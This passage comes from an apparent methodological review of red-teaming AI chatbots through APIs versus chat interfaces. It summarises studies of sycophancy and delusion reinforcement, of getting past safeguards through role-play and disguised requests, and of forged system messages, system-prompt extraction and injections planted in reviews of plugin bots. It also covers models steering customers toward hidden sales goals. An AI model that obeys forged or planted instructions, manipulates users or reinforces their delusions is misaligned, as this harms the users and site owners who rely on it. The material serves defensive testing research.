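In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations in which a chatbot might encourage a user's delusions, whereas the other comparisons use single questions. They used 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies, apparent mania and home-made scientific theories. Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user willing to be led.

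For the chat half of the experiment, research assistants copied each of Kimi's messages into ChatGPT and copied the reply back. They used paid accounts, and they used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. For the API half, software passed the messages through OpenRouter. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, which gave them 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

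Two assistants graded every reply. They marked each instance of four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help), and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and interface | All harmful | All protective | Sycophancy only | Suggesting help only |
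|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 0.77 (0.26) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.27) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than through the chat interface. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but the evidence is weak. The difference in harmful behaviour is smaller than either standard error, and with 14 conversations per interface, the difference in protective behaviour could also be chance. The two human graders agreed only moderately, but the researchers found the same overall pattern when they used either grader alone or a language model as the grader.

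Testing only through the API would also have exaggerated OpenAI's progress. GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was about 6.5 times lower than GPT-4o's through the API, but only about 3.3 times lower in chat, where most people use these models.

At the start of a conversation, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated far more through the API than in chat, but the gap narrowed and was gone after turn 15. In chat, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around turn 4 and less often later. One assistant noted a conversation that began with calming advice and a recommendation of professional help, then started to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. A tester who stopped after the first few turns would have thought the chat product much safer than it was in a long conversation.

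### A model name whose behaviour reversed

Kirgis and colleagues called GPT-5 through the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI says points to the version currently in ChatGPT. They compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by co-author Samuel Paech. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

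An update to GPT-5 seems a more plausible explanation than a change in the test setup, because GPT-4o's API results stayed about the same over the two months between the two sets of tests.

A safety report based on the August results would have been badly wrong by October, and readers could not have known that from the model's name. The same problem can affect a paired study if the researchers collect the API answers one month and the chat answers the next. They might then report a difference between interfaces when the real difference is between two versions of the model.

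Some versions last only a few days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a week because it made the model too flattering. A test run that week would accurately describe a version that was no longer available by the time the results were published.

A dated API version protects against such changes, but it may stop matching the chat product as that product changes. A "latest" name follows the chat product more closely, but nobody can repeat the test once the model behind the name changes. Wang and colleagues used a dated name for GPT-5.4 and a "latest" name for GPT-5.3. They sent each question to the API and the chat interface within seconds, which reduces the problem for either kind of name, although their averages still cover eleven weeks in which the products may have changed.

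### Why the studies point in different directions

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Cantor and colleagues penalised the system for directly answering dangerous questions, so any safeguard that made the chat product more cautious improved its result. Such safeguards do not obviously help with maths problems.

Refusals probably don't explain the chat products' lower accuracy either, because the products answered nearly every question. Wang and colleagues could extract an answer from 99.9% of the responses, and Encarnación and colleagues counted only six refusals in 4,812. Nobody outside the companies knows why the chat products got more questions wrong.

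The researchers may also have been testing different models. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest API name they could find but couldn't verify that both ran the same version, which they call a central limitation. Lipphardt and colleagues identify their API model only as GPT-5. OpenAI offered a separate API model for studying ChatGPT's behaviour, and Kirgis and colleagues note that most business customers used a different one. Even models with the same name can differ in their final training or in how much the provider has compressed them to save computing power.

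Chat products also have hidden steps between the user and the model. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did this. They could not check whether ChatGPT had moved any of their GPT-4o conversations, but if it had, that would help explain why GPT-4o's chat scores fell between its API scores and GPT-5's.

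Chat interfaces can also store information about the user, unlike a bare API call. Most of these studies removed that information, but Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) kept it in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. They first gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs. Then 15 volunteers filled in the same questionnaires and asked their usual chatbots to fill them in too. The volunteers used their own accounts on products with memory features and started a new chat for each questionnaire.

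The researchers report correlations between the users' answers and their chatbots' answers. They use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns in a model's answers and don't claim that models have human traits. If the correlations are real, a tester with a new account may not see the same behaviour as someone who has used the product for months. But this was a pilot with 15 people who chose their own chatbots, so it can't separate the effect of memory from differences between models. Even without memory, many models' answers through the API changed noticeably between runs, especially on the questionnaires about anxiety and depression.

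The studies also took place at different times. Kirgis and Lipphardt and their colleagues tested GPT-5 in October 2025, while Wang and colleagues tested its successors the following spring. OpenAI may have changed the models and the safeguards around them in between, so combining the studies into one average difference between APIs and chat products would be a mistake.

### From an API result to a chat product

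A tester who finds a failure through an API has good reason to try the same prompt in chat, but can't tell from the API result how often chat users would see the failure. In the suicide study, very high-risk prompts got a direct answer an average of 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in chat. If a single prompt had those rates, a tester would need 11 tries through the API for a 95% chance of seeing a direct answer, but 64 tries in chat. A few refusals in chat would therefore be weak evidence that the product had fixed the problem.

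An API test that finds no problem also doesn't show that the chat product has none. Haiku was twice as sycophantic in chat as through the API, and GPT-5 may have been less protective in chat. The API test may also have left out web search and memory.

A tester also can't correct an API score by subtracting a fixed amount. The 3.4-point average from Wang and colleagues combines gaps that range from 28 points in the API's favour to 3 points in the chat product's favour. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks, where a filter might stop nearly every attack or none. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that their attacks on GPT-5 through the API succeeded 70% of the time. That rate could be much lower in ChatGPT, or possibly higher with a method suited to the chat window.

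Testers can get a better estimate for their own prompts by running a sample of them several times through both the API and the chat interface on the same day. Forty prompts sent three times each is 120 chat queries, which a patient person could enter by hand. If API and chat answers to the same prompt disagree much more often than two chat answers do, the tester has evidence of a real difference between the products.

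Such a small sample can only reveal large gaps, like the one Cantor and colleagues found for high-risk prompts. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. Even a large sample wouldn't identify the cause of a difference.

For some products, testing through the API is more relevant. Cantor and colleagues warn that applications built on an API may lack the safeguards of the provider's own chatbot. If a shop builds its support bot on Claude's API, testing the Claude app instead could make that bot look safer than it is.

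## Testing through a chat interface

More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to a figure that Wang and colleagues cite, and almost all of them use the app or the website. A failure in the chat product can therefore reach the public directly. Such a failure is also hard to investigate because an outside tester has only the chat page, whereas a shop can show a tester its own bot's instructions and logs.

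### What the product adds and withholds

The provider's server stores the conversation, so testing small variations can take many messages. Trying ten versions of the twentieth message takes 200 messages if the tester starts over each time. If the product lets users edit a message they have already sent, it takes 29, and the earlier turns stay fixed. Users can't edit the model's replies, though, and the page doesn't show what happens to the abandoned versions. The model presumably no longer receives them, but the product may still count them against the account or save something from them to memory.

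Testers can usually see whether memory is on and sometimes read its contents, but they can't see which parts went into a given prompt. Switching memory off may not make the user anonymous. Wang and colleagues also opened a fresh browser without cookies for each query, because a platform might respond to session tokens or to the browser's technical characteristics.

The type of account can also affect how a chatbot responds. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (FedScoop, 2026) reports the response from SpaceXAI, which runs Grok. The company said that its moderation policies vary and that GAO's paid US accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. A free user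 might therefore get a refusal where GAO got an answer, and neither would know that the account type was the reason.

The product may also choose the model. The tester sees at most a label, which can cover several models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models in GAO's test as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT-5 series includes many models, so this description isn't enough to repeat the ChatGPT test. Wang and colleagues kept the network and the subscription tier the same to reduce such hidden differences, but couldn't rule out that a company was testing different versions on different users.

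A filter that checks text as the model writes it may catch a problem only after the user has read half the answer. A notice or a gap then replaces the text, and a tester without a screen recording may have no evidence that the model answered at all. Text can also disappear later. Two of the companies in GAO's test removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether this was a safeguard or an error, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

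A chat product may also pass a blocked request to a second model, as Anthropic's API can. API callers can check which model answered, but chat users must rely on any notice the page displays. Without a notice, a bland answer could mean that the first model handled the question safely, or that a filter blocked the request and a more cautious model answered. The tester may also attribute a harmful answer to the wrong model.

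Usage caps can also change the model. When a user reaches the cap, some products stop accepting messages and others switch to a smaller model. A tester who misses the switch may treat results from two models as results from one. The tester may also be unable to tell whether the account has used up its normal allowance or the provider has restricted it because of the prompts.

When a bot check interrupts a test, the tester gets a puzzle, a login page or an error instead of an answer. An error of this kind stopped Lipphardt and colleagues from automating their study. A script that saves whatever text is on the page can wrongly record any of these as a refusal. The tester also can't tell whether the speed of the messages, their content or the network connection triggered the check.

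### Was it the model, a filter or a fault?

The wording of a refusal provides some evidence of whether a filter or the model produced it. If a prompt gets exactly the same sentence twenty times, a filter probably produced it, whereas a model's own refusals tend to vary. This isn't conclusive, because a model can learn a stock phrase, and a product can have a model write the message that follows a filter's block. Asking the chatbot why it refused is less useful, because the model may have no record of what the filter did and can produce a plausible explanation anyway.

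Response times can also give clues about a chatbot's defences. MasterKey, a 2023 research project, was an early attempt to work out the defences of commercial chatbots from outside, and it relied partly on timing. A request that fails at once was probably blocked by an input filter, while an answer that stops partway suggests a check on the output. Timing is harder to interpret now that models may reason out of sight for seconds or minutes before they answer.

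Often the tester can't settle the question and has to report what appeared on the page. The choice of categories then affects the result. Suppose 100 prompts produce 30 harmful answers that stay on the page, 10 that the product withdraws after displaying them, 50 refusals and 10 technical errors. The success rate is 30% if the tester counts withdrawn answers as failed attacks and keeps errors in the total. It is 44% if the tester counts withdrawn answers as successes and leaves out the errors. Both methods are defensible, because a user who has read a dangerous answer can still use it after it disappears, but someone measuring whether the filter works may want to count the withdrawal as a block. Reporting the four counts separately lets readers calculate the rate either way.

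### How far the time goes

Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours, or 50 an hour, which would be 1,200 a day if a script ran around the clock. The table's last column applies the earlier formula for repeated tries. It gives the highest success rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with every try failing.

| Tries, one message each | Time at 50 an hour | Possible success rate if all fail |
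|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | 14% |
| 150 | 3 hours | 2% |
| 1,200 | 1 day | 0.25% |
| 2,995 | 2.5 days | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.3 days | 0.03% |

Long conversations use up this budget quickly. A 20-message conversation takes 24 minutes, so the script can run 60 a day. Even if all 60 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Repeating the conversation 2,995 times would take almost 50 days, and the product would probably have changed by then.

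At the same pace, a person sends 400 messages in an eight-hour day, so the 2,995 tries would take seven and a half working days and 10,000 would take five working weeks. Reading the answers can take longer than sending the prompts. Kirgis and colleagues needed only 560 messages for their chat tests, which would take about 11 hours to send at this pace, but two research assistants also had to grade every reply.

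Red teamers may not be able to sustain this pace, which no provider guarantees. Wang and colleagues chose it to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering bot detection, and they asked mostly harmless benchmark questions. Red teamers send prompts that are likely to trigger safeguards, and a provider may respond by closing the account, as happened to one of GAO's investigators, though only after the testing had ended.

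### What browser connectors do

A browser connector is software that types into a web page and reads the reply. PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft, includes one based on Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. The connector lets the rest of the toolkit, including its attacker and judge models, treat a web page as a target.

The tester has to write code for each page. PyRIT's *Generic Playwright Target* calls this code an interaction function. It identifies the text box, the send button and the part of the page that holds the chatbot's messages. The example function counts the chatbot's existing messages, types the prompt, clicks the button, waits for the count to go up and copies the newest message. It works on a toy chatbot running on the tester's own computer. Another product would need different code, and a page redesign could break code that already works.

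Using that example on a live product could also produce bad data. Many chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a function that copies the message as soon as it appears might save only the first few words. If the function waits until the model has finished, it can miss text that the product has already withdrawn, or save an answer without recording that the product withdrew it a minute later. A red teamer's version therefore needs to read the page several times and keep each copy.

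Microsoft's own assistants are easier to connect. PyRIT's *Playwright Copilot Target* includes code for the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and it can attach to a browser where the tester is already logged in. In its demonstration, an attacker model tries to get Copilot to tell an offensive joke about Bavarians, and a judge model decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge's instructions exclude replies that merely imply that the user enjoys such jokes.

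According to PyRIT, its generic connector accepts only text and images, and testers can limit the number of requests per minute. Wang and colleagues released software for querying ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites. Such tools save typing and record answers consistently, but they don't give testers access to anything the page doesn't expose.

### Which methods remain practical

The table applies the time budget to the main types of attack. "Permitted automation" means a script that the provider allows, and getting permission is often harder than writing the script.

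| Method | By hand | With permitted automation |
|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreak | Yes | Not applicable |
| Transfer of a finished prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Long adaptive conversation | Yes: 24 minutes for 20 messages | Yes: 60 a day at that length |
| Indirect injection | If the product reads outside content | If the product reads outside content |
| Attacker model with a judge, 25 tries per goal | A few goals: 30 minutes each | Yes: 48 goals a day |
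| Repeated sampling | For failure rates down to about 2% | Down to about 0.1%, in two and a half days |
| Search on refusals alone, thousands of tries | No | Rarely: 10,000 tries take over eight days |
| Search guided by log-probabilities or gradients | No | No |
| Prefill, forged history, new system prompt | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No |

Testers can prepare a prompt elsewhere, for instance with a gradient search on a local model, and then try it in the chat window with a single message. If it works, they have found a failure in the product itself.

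Automation helps most with the methods in the middle of the table, where it replaces a week of typing with a few days of waiting, though it doesn't make an impossible method possible. There is less reason to automate a long conversation, because 20 messages are quick to type and a person can notice when a reply partly concedes a point and press on it.

### How people attack chatbots by hand

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were getting language models to misbehave in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included professional security testers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023 and produced nearly 27 hours of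 video. Where possible, interviewees shared their screens and demonstrated an attack.

Most participants who weren't professional red teamers said they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. At 50 messages an hour, that is about a dozen to a couple of hundred messages, which is well within a chat product's limits. The work was mostly trial and error, and one participant compared it to "hacking at something with a machete", but Inie and colleagues sorted it into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

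Some of the professionals had tried a more systematic approach. A member of one company's red team described starting with an algorithmic framework from academic research, then starting over for later systems and doing what people on Twitter had been doing for months. This fits the claim of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers mostly guess, but it is one person's account from a time when very little automated software for attacking chatbots existed.

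Most participants kept poor records. They stored prompts in notes apps or scattered documents, or relied on memory, and many said they ought to be more organized. The wider community shared its discoveries as screenshots, which are hard to check because they usually leave out the failed attempts and the account settings, and may omit the earlier part of the conversation. Companies also kept updating the models, so an attack that worked one day might fail the next.

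People who attack chatbots for criminal purposes may work quite differently from the people in this sample. Inie and colleagues looked for people who discussed their attacks openly, and found that none of them wanted to cause harm, though they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews also predate most of today's safeguards, so the 15-minute figure may be too low for a current product.

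Inie and colleagues summarise a study by Liu and others, who collected 78 prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks and sorted them into ten patterns. The prompts consistently got past ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. Such a collection shows which methods people thought worth sharing, but not how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, because few people post their failures. Providers can read the same websites, so public prompts are probably among the first they block. They are still a quick first test, because an old public prompt that still works reveals a basic weakness. Sending 78 of them once each takes about an hour and a half at the pace above.

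In another study they summarise, Yu and others asked 92 people with different backgrounds to try to jailbreak language models. People without special training could do it, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. A red team of only experts may therefore find failures that most users wouldn't reach, but it can't assume that novices would find none.

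### Tests by advocacy groups, journalists and auditors

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 with three accounts posing as American 13-year-olds. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes one persona with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight and one interested in alcohol and drugs. Each account sent 20 prompts in a conversation of up to two hours. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, the researchers recorded their screens and could easily get round ChatGPT's refusals by claiming that the information was for a friend or a presentation.

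CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. Teenagers would use the chat product rather than the API, and Cantor and colleagues found that chat products were more cautious than APIs with high-risk questions about suicide, so 53% may be too high for ChatGPT. CCDH had a good reason to repeat the prompts, and the API made this easy. But a permitted script sending 50 prompts an hour could send all 1,200 in 24 hours, so a future test of this size could use the chat product.

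In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. They used 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) reports that eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, while the other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more often than not. Perplexity and Meta AI performed worst, helping in 100% and 97% of responses respectively, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

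Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses and in all 18 scenarios. A chatbot can refuse some questions within a scenario and still help with the plan, so counting by scenario will usually make it look worse. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is large by either measure. Chatbots with similar scores are harder to rank, because responses within one scenario aren't independent and there are only 18 scenarios.

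CCDH published the results in March 2026. Google objected that the test had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and said that in its own check the current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts. The objection is hard to dismiss because outsiders can't repeat the test on the earlier version, but it doesn't show that the original finding was wrong about the product people were using in December.

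GAO's covert test went further into the attack than CCDH's but had fewer trials. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that investigators randomly assigned two of the four products to a scenario about an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They ran one test on each product. All four products triggered safeguards, and the investigators got past them every time, in less than 12 hours per product. GAO withheld its prompts but listed general techniques, all of which a person can use by typing. They include role-play, disguising the purpose of a request and building up in small steps, as in Crescendo.

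One of the companies told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received harmless answers, another third were refused, and the rest were redirected to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators still got the information they were after. Whether they reached that goal is more relevant to this kind of threat, because a determined attacker can accept hundreds of refusals. The company's breakdown of individual prompts is a better indication of how much persistence the attack required.

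GAO's investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. They then consulted experts and visited sites, and judged the plans largely viable despite mistakes such as inaccurate maps. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from the rest. Anthropic pointed out that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. In a letter covered by WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings, although it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The test is good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence of how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. It can't rank the products,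 because each had only one trial and the test used two different scenarios.

OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. If those 325 responses were the whole ChatGPT test, GAO's investigators needed to send only about one message every two minutes to finish within 12 hours. They chose each message after reading the older model's last reply, and would have written different ones in response to Astra's refusals. The replay therefore shows that Astra resists messages written for the older model, but an investigator with another 12 hours might still get past its refusals.

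## Custom applications: field measurements and case reports

When someone tests ChatGPT from outside, all the layers they can't see belong to OpenAI. A shop's support bot may involve three companies: the shop, the firm that sells it the chatbot software, and the provider of the model. Any of them can cause a failure, and a visitor usually can't tell which one did.

### What an application adds to a model

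A custom application combines a model with the application developer's instructions, retrieved documents and tools. Ordinary web code connects these parts, builds each request to the model and displays the answer.

Instructions in the system prompt can work against the customer. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an airline chatbot. The customer asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. With no sales goal in the system prompt, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Of the 15 models in the study, 14 followed hidden goals of this kind.

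An outsider who reads only the conversation would struggle to prove that the business was responsible, since models sometimes push an option without any such goal. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell the two cases apart. When the system prompt also included an instruction to hide the goal, the software scored 53% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Training it on a wider range of instructions raised the score to 84%. These were laboratory tests, so they don't show how many companies give their bots such goals.

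The web code can also have flaws unrelated to the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing application at Microsoft that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. Someone could have reached the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. A tester who tried only jailbreaks would have missed this flaw. The developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network.

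### Inputs and effects outside the chat box

Suppose a tester, with the shop's permission, puts a harmless test instruction in a review of a wool jumper. The bot's software may not reread the site until the following week. Even then, it may retrieve the review only when somebody asks about that jumper, so a tester who asks about socks gets a normal answer. If the instruction makes the bot message the shop's staff, the visitor's page may not change.

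An ordinary reply in the chat window is therefore weak evidence that an injection failed. The chatbot's owner may also be unable to tell whether it failed. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 15 chatbot products that automatically read a website's text, and 13 of them didn't show the owner which passages the bot had retrieved. Some owners could find that information in the model provider's logs, if they knew to look there.

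### Where the conversation is stored

API callers store the conversation themselves, and consumer chat products store it on the provider's server. The developer of a custom application chooses where to store it.

A developer can store the conversation on a server, so that the visitor's browser sends only the new message, or leave it in the browser, which then sends back the whole conversation each time. Visitors can change what their browsers send. If the browser sends the whole conversation and the server doesn't check it, a visitor can rewrite the bot's earlier replies or add a message labelled as coming from the system. That gives the visitor some of the control that normally belongs to the developer.

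False labels matter because providers train models to give system instructions more authority than a user's messages, and to trust retrieved text least. This training, called the instruction hierarchy, helps only if the labels are right. A model that would ignore an instruction from a visitor may obey it when it appears to come from the developer.

A well-understood remedy is for the developer to keep the conversation on the server. If it has to stay in the browser, the server can give each genuine message a digital signature, which is a code calculated from the text and a secret key. A visitor without the key can't produce a valid code for a changed or invented message.

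### Seventeen plugins on more than 10,000 websites

Kaya and colleagues set out to measure how many public websites have this flaw. They studied chatbot plugins, add-ons that let a site owner set up a bot without much programming. They left out enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, so their results mostly describe bots that small organizations set up.

They began with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. A search of its plugin marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot" returned 116 results. They excluded plugins for reasons such as having fewer than 50 installations, not using a language model or not running on their test site, which left seven. They also found ten plugins that work on any website, using search engines and comparison articles.

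Each plugin leaves a marker in the code of a page that uses it. The researchers searched for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web covering 38.3 million domains. They found 10,417 websites using the plugins, or about one in 3,700. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The sites included local governments, universities and international airports as well as small shops.

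A marker doesn't prove that a site has a working bot, so the researchers visited 200 of the sites, chosen at random, in September 2024. Of these, 195 were still online, 180 still had the marker, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 had one that answered. Those 125 were 62.5% of the 200, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 69%. Thirteen of the broken bots had run out of OpenAI credit.

The researchers installed all 17 plugins on their own test site and watched what the browser sent. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, let the browser supply the conversation history and didn't check it. All eight accepted forged replies from the bot, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the forgeries to the site's owner.

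The 8,000 websites with the vulnerable software include those where the bot no longer worked. If 62.5% of the 8,000 had a working bot, about 5,000 bots were open to this kind of forgery.

### Forged messages on live bots

The researchers then tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin, trying to get each bot to reveal its system prompt. They included their contact details in every request, gave site owners a way to opt out, and kept the tests within their own temporary conversations.

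A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of the bots. A forged system message worked on 56%, and a forged reply from the bot on 55%. In total, 219 of the 300 bots (73%) revealed what looked like a system prompt.

The jump from 1% to 56% probably exaggerates the effect of the false label, because the forged messages also contained a more forceful instruction than the plain request. The researchers had no original prompts to compare with, and counted any reply with at least three sentences that read like a system prompt as an extraction. A bot could in theory have made one up, but 31% of the extracted prompts exactly matched templates that the plugin's developer had published, which a model would be very unlikely to invent.

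About three quarters of the prompts were a published template with minor changes, so anyone who can recognise the plugin can make a good guess at the bot's hidden instructions without exploiting the flaw.

### The same attacks on a simulated shop

To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated bot for a water bottle shop. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and put the same attack text either in an ordinary visitor's message or in a forged one. The attacks had three goals: revealing the system prompt, writing computer code (which a shop's bot has no reason to do), and making a tool that notifies staff send a malicious link to the whole company.

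They also varied the bot's own instructions. The "loose" version told it to act as a sales agent. The "strict" version told it not to do anything unrelated to that role, and the last version added an explicit ban on coding. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded over ten runs on each model.

| Attacker's goal | Bot's instructions | Visitor's message | Forged bot reply | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
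|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Reveal system prompt | Strict, no coding | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Strict, no coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
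| Misuse the tool | Strict, no coding | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forging as a three- to eightfold rise in unintended behaviour such as writing code, but their results vary more than that range suggests. Against strict instructions, coding attacks that never worked without forging often worked with it, and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. For misuse of the tool, a forged bot reply less than doubled the success rate.

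The last column can't be compared directly with the others because it covers only the five OpenAI models. The Anthropic and Google models accepted just one system message and usually returned an error when a plugin sent another. On the OpenAI models, an ordinary visitor's message led to tool misuse at most 2% of the time, so forging a system message greatly increased the success rate there too.

Stricter instructions protected the bot against coding requests but not against misuse of its tool. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the tool's own instructions to guard against hijacking, attacks on tools fell by 40% to 75%. Site owners who give a bot a tool therefore need to secure the tool separately. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April, 144 of its bots were using them, including 42 with tools built by the site's own developers.

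The tests used one fixed wording per goal, and their newest models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a bot on a current model would behave. But a better model doesn't fix a plugin that fails to check the conversation history, and some API changes could make this flaw worse. For example, newer Claude models accept system messages mid-conversation, so a plugin that forwards unchecked history might pass on forged system messages that the API used to reject.

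### Reviews that reach the bot

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can read a website's text automatically, and none of them separated the site owner's text from text that visitors had posted. Seven gave everything they retrieved the authority of a system message. On a site that publishes reviews and uses one of these seven, any customer could in principle write text that the chatbot treats as an instruction from its developer.

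Kaya and colleagues didn't want to plant instructions on real websites, so they looked for bots that had already read customers' text. They randomly picked 100 shopping sites that had a working bot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked each of the 36 bots about specific reviews, such as why a particular customer had complained. Thirteen answered with details from the review.

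With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 13% runs from about 8% to 21%. The true share may be higher than measured, because the researchers asked each bot at most five questions and some bots declined to discuss individual customers. But all 100 sites used the same plugin, so the 13% can't be applied to every shop with a chatbot. The figure also measures only exposure, since nobody tested whether those 13 bots would follow an instruction in a review.

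In the simulated shop, the researchers planted a review telling the bot to search the web for a competitor's products, then had an innocent customer ask about the item. When the software labelled the retrieved text as tool output, the least trusted role, the attack worked 6% to 13% of the time on average, depending on the setup. When the software added the text to the end of the system prompt, as several plugins did, the attack worked 28% to 41% of the time. Some of the more capable models followed the planted instruction in every run, possibly because they are better at following instructions.

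### How often people plant instructions

A bot that reads reviews is at risk only if somebody posts a malicious one. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for thousands of phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 of the 24.8 million websites in the sample.

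Visitors had written only 220 of these (1.8%), in places such as comment sections. Site operators had put most of the others on their own pages, often to confuse or identify AI programs that collect web content. Attacks through product reviews therefore appear to be rare so far. But a search for known phrases misses any instruction worded like normal text, and a competent attacker would presumably avoid the obvious phrases.

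Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would obey such instructions while summarising a page. The models complied up to 8% of the time with plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its HTML structure. The plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study mostly used the riskier format, discarding the HTML structure and keeping the visible text. However, about 70% of the planted instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so a plugin that collects only visible text would never read them.

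### What the plugin developers fixed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight plugins about the forged histories. Four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its server and offered stricter instruction templates. About half of the 8,000 websites used that plugin, so the repair removed roughly half of the problem.

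The developer of the second most popular plugin was reluctant to fix the flaw completely, because some of its customers' setups depend on changing messages. It added a warning to its logs instead. The others hadn't fixed the flaw by the time the researchers published. About 5,700 websites were using one of the seven unfixed plugins in April 2025, although not all of them would have had a working bot.

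The researchers also warned the developers of the two most popular plugins about bots that read customers' text, and neither had acted. That problem is harder to solve than forged history, since an owner may want the bot to answer questions about reviews. The researchers wrote a program that uses a language model to find visitors' text on a page so the owner can exclude it. It worked on ten shopping sites with one false alarm, at about five cents a page, but nobody has tested it against an attacker trying to fool it.

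Some of the reported flaws required no prompting, and a tester who only typed into the chat box would have missed them. Four plugins sent the bot's system prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text. Another, used on more than 130 websites, exposed the owner's OpenAI key, which anyone could have used to run up charges.

### Microsoft's tests of its own products

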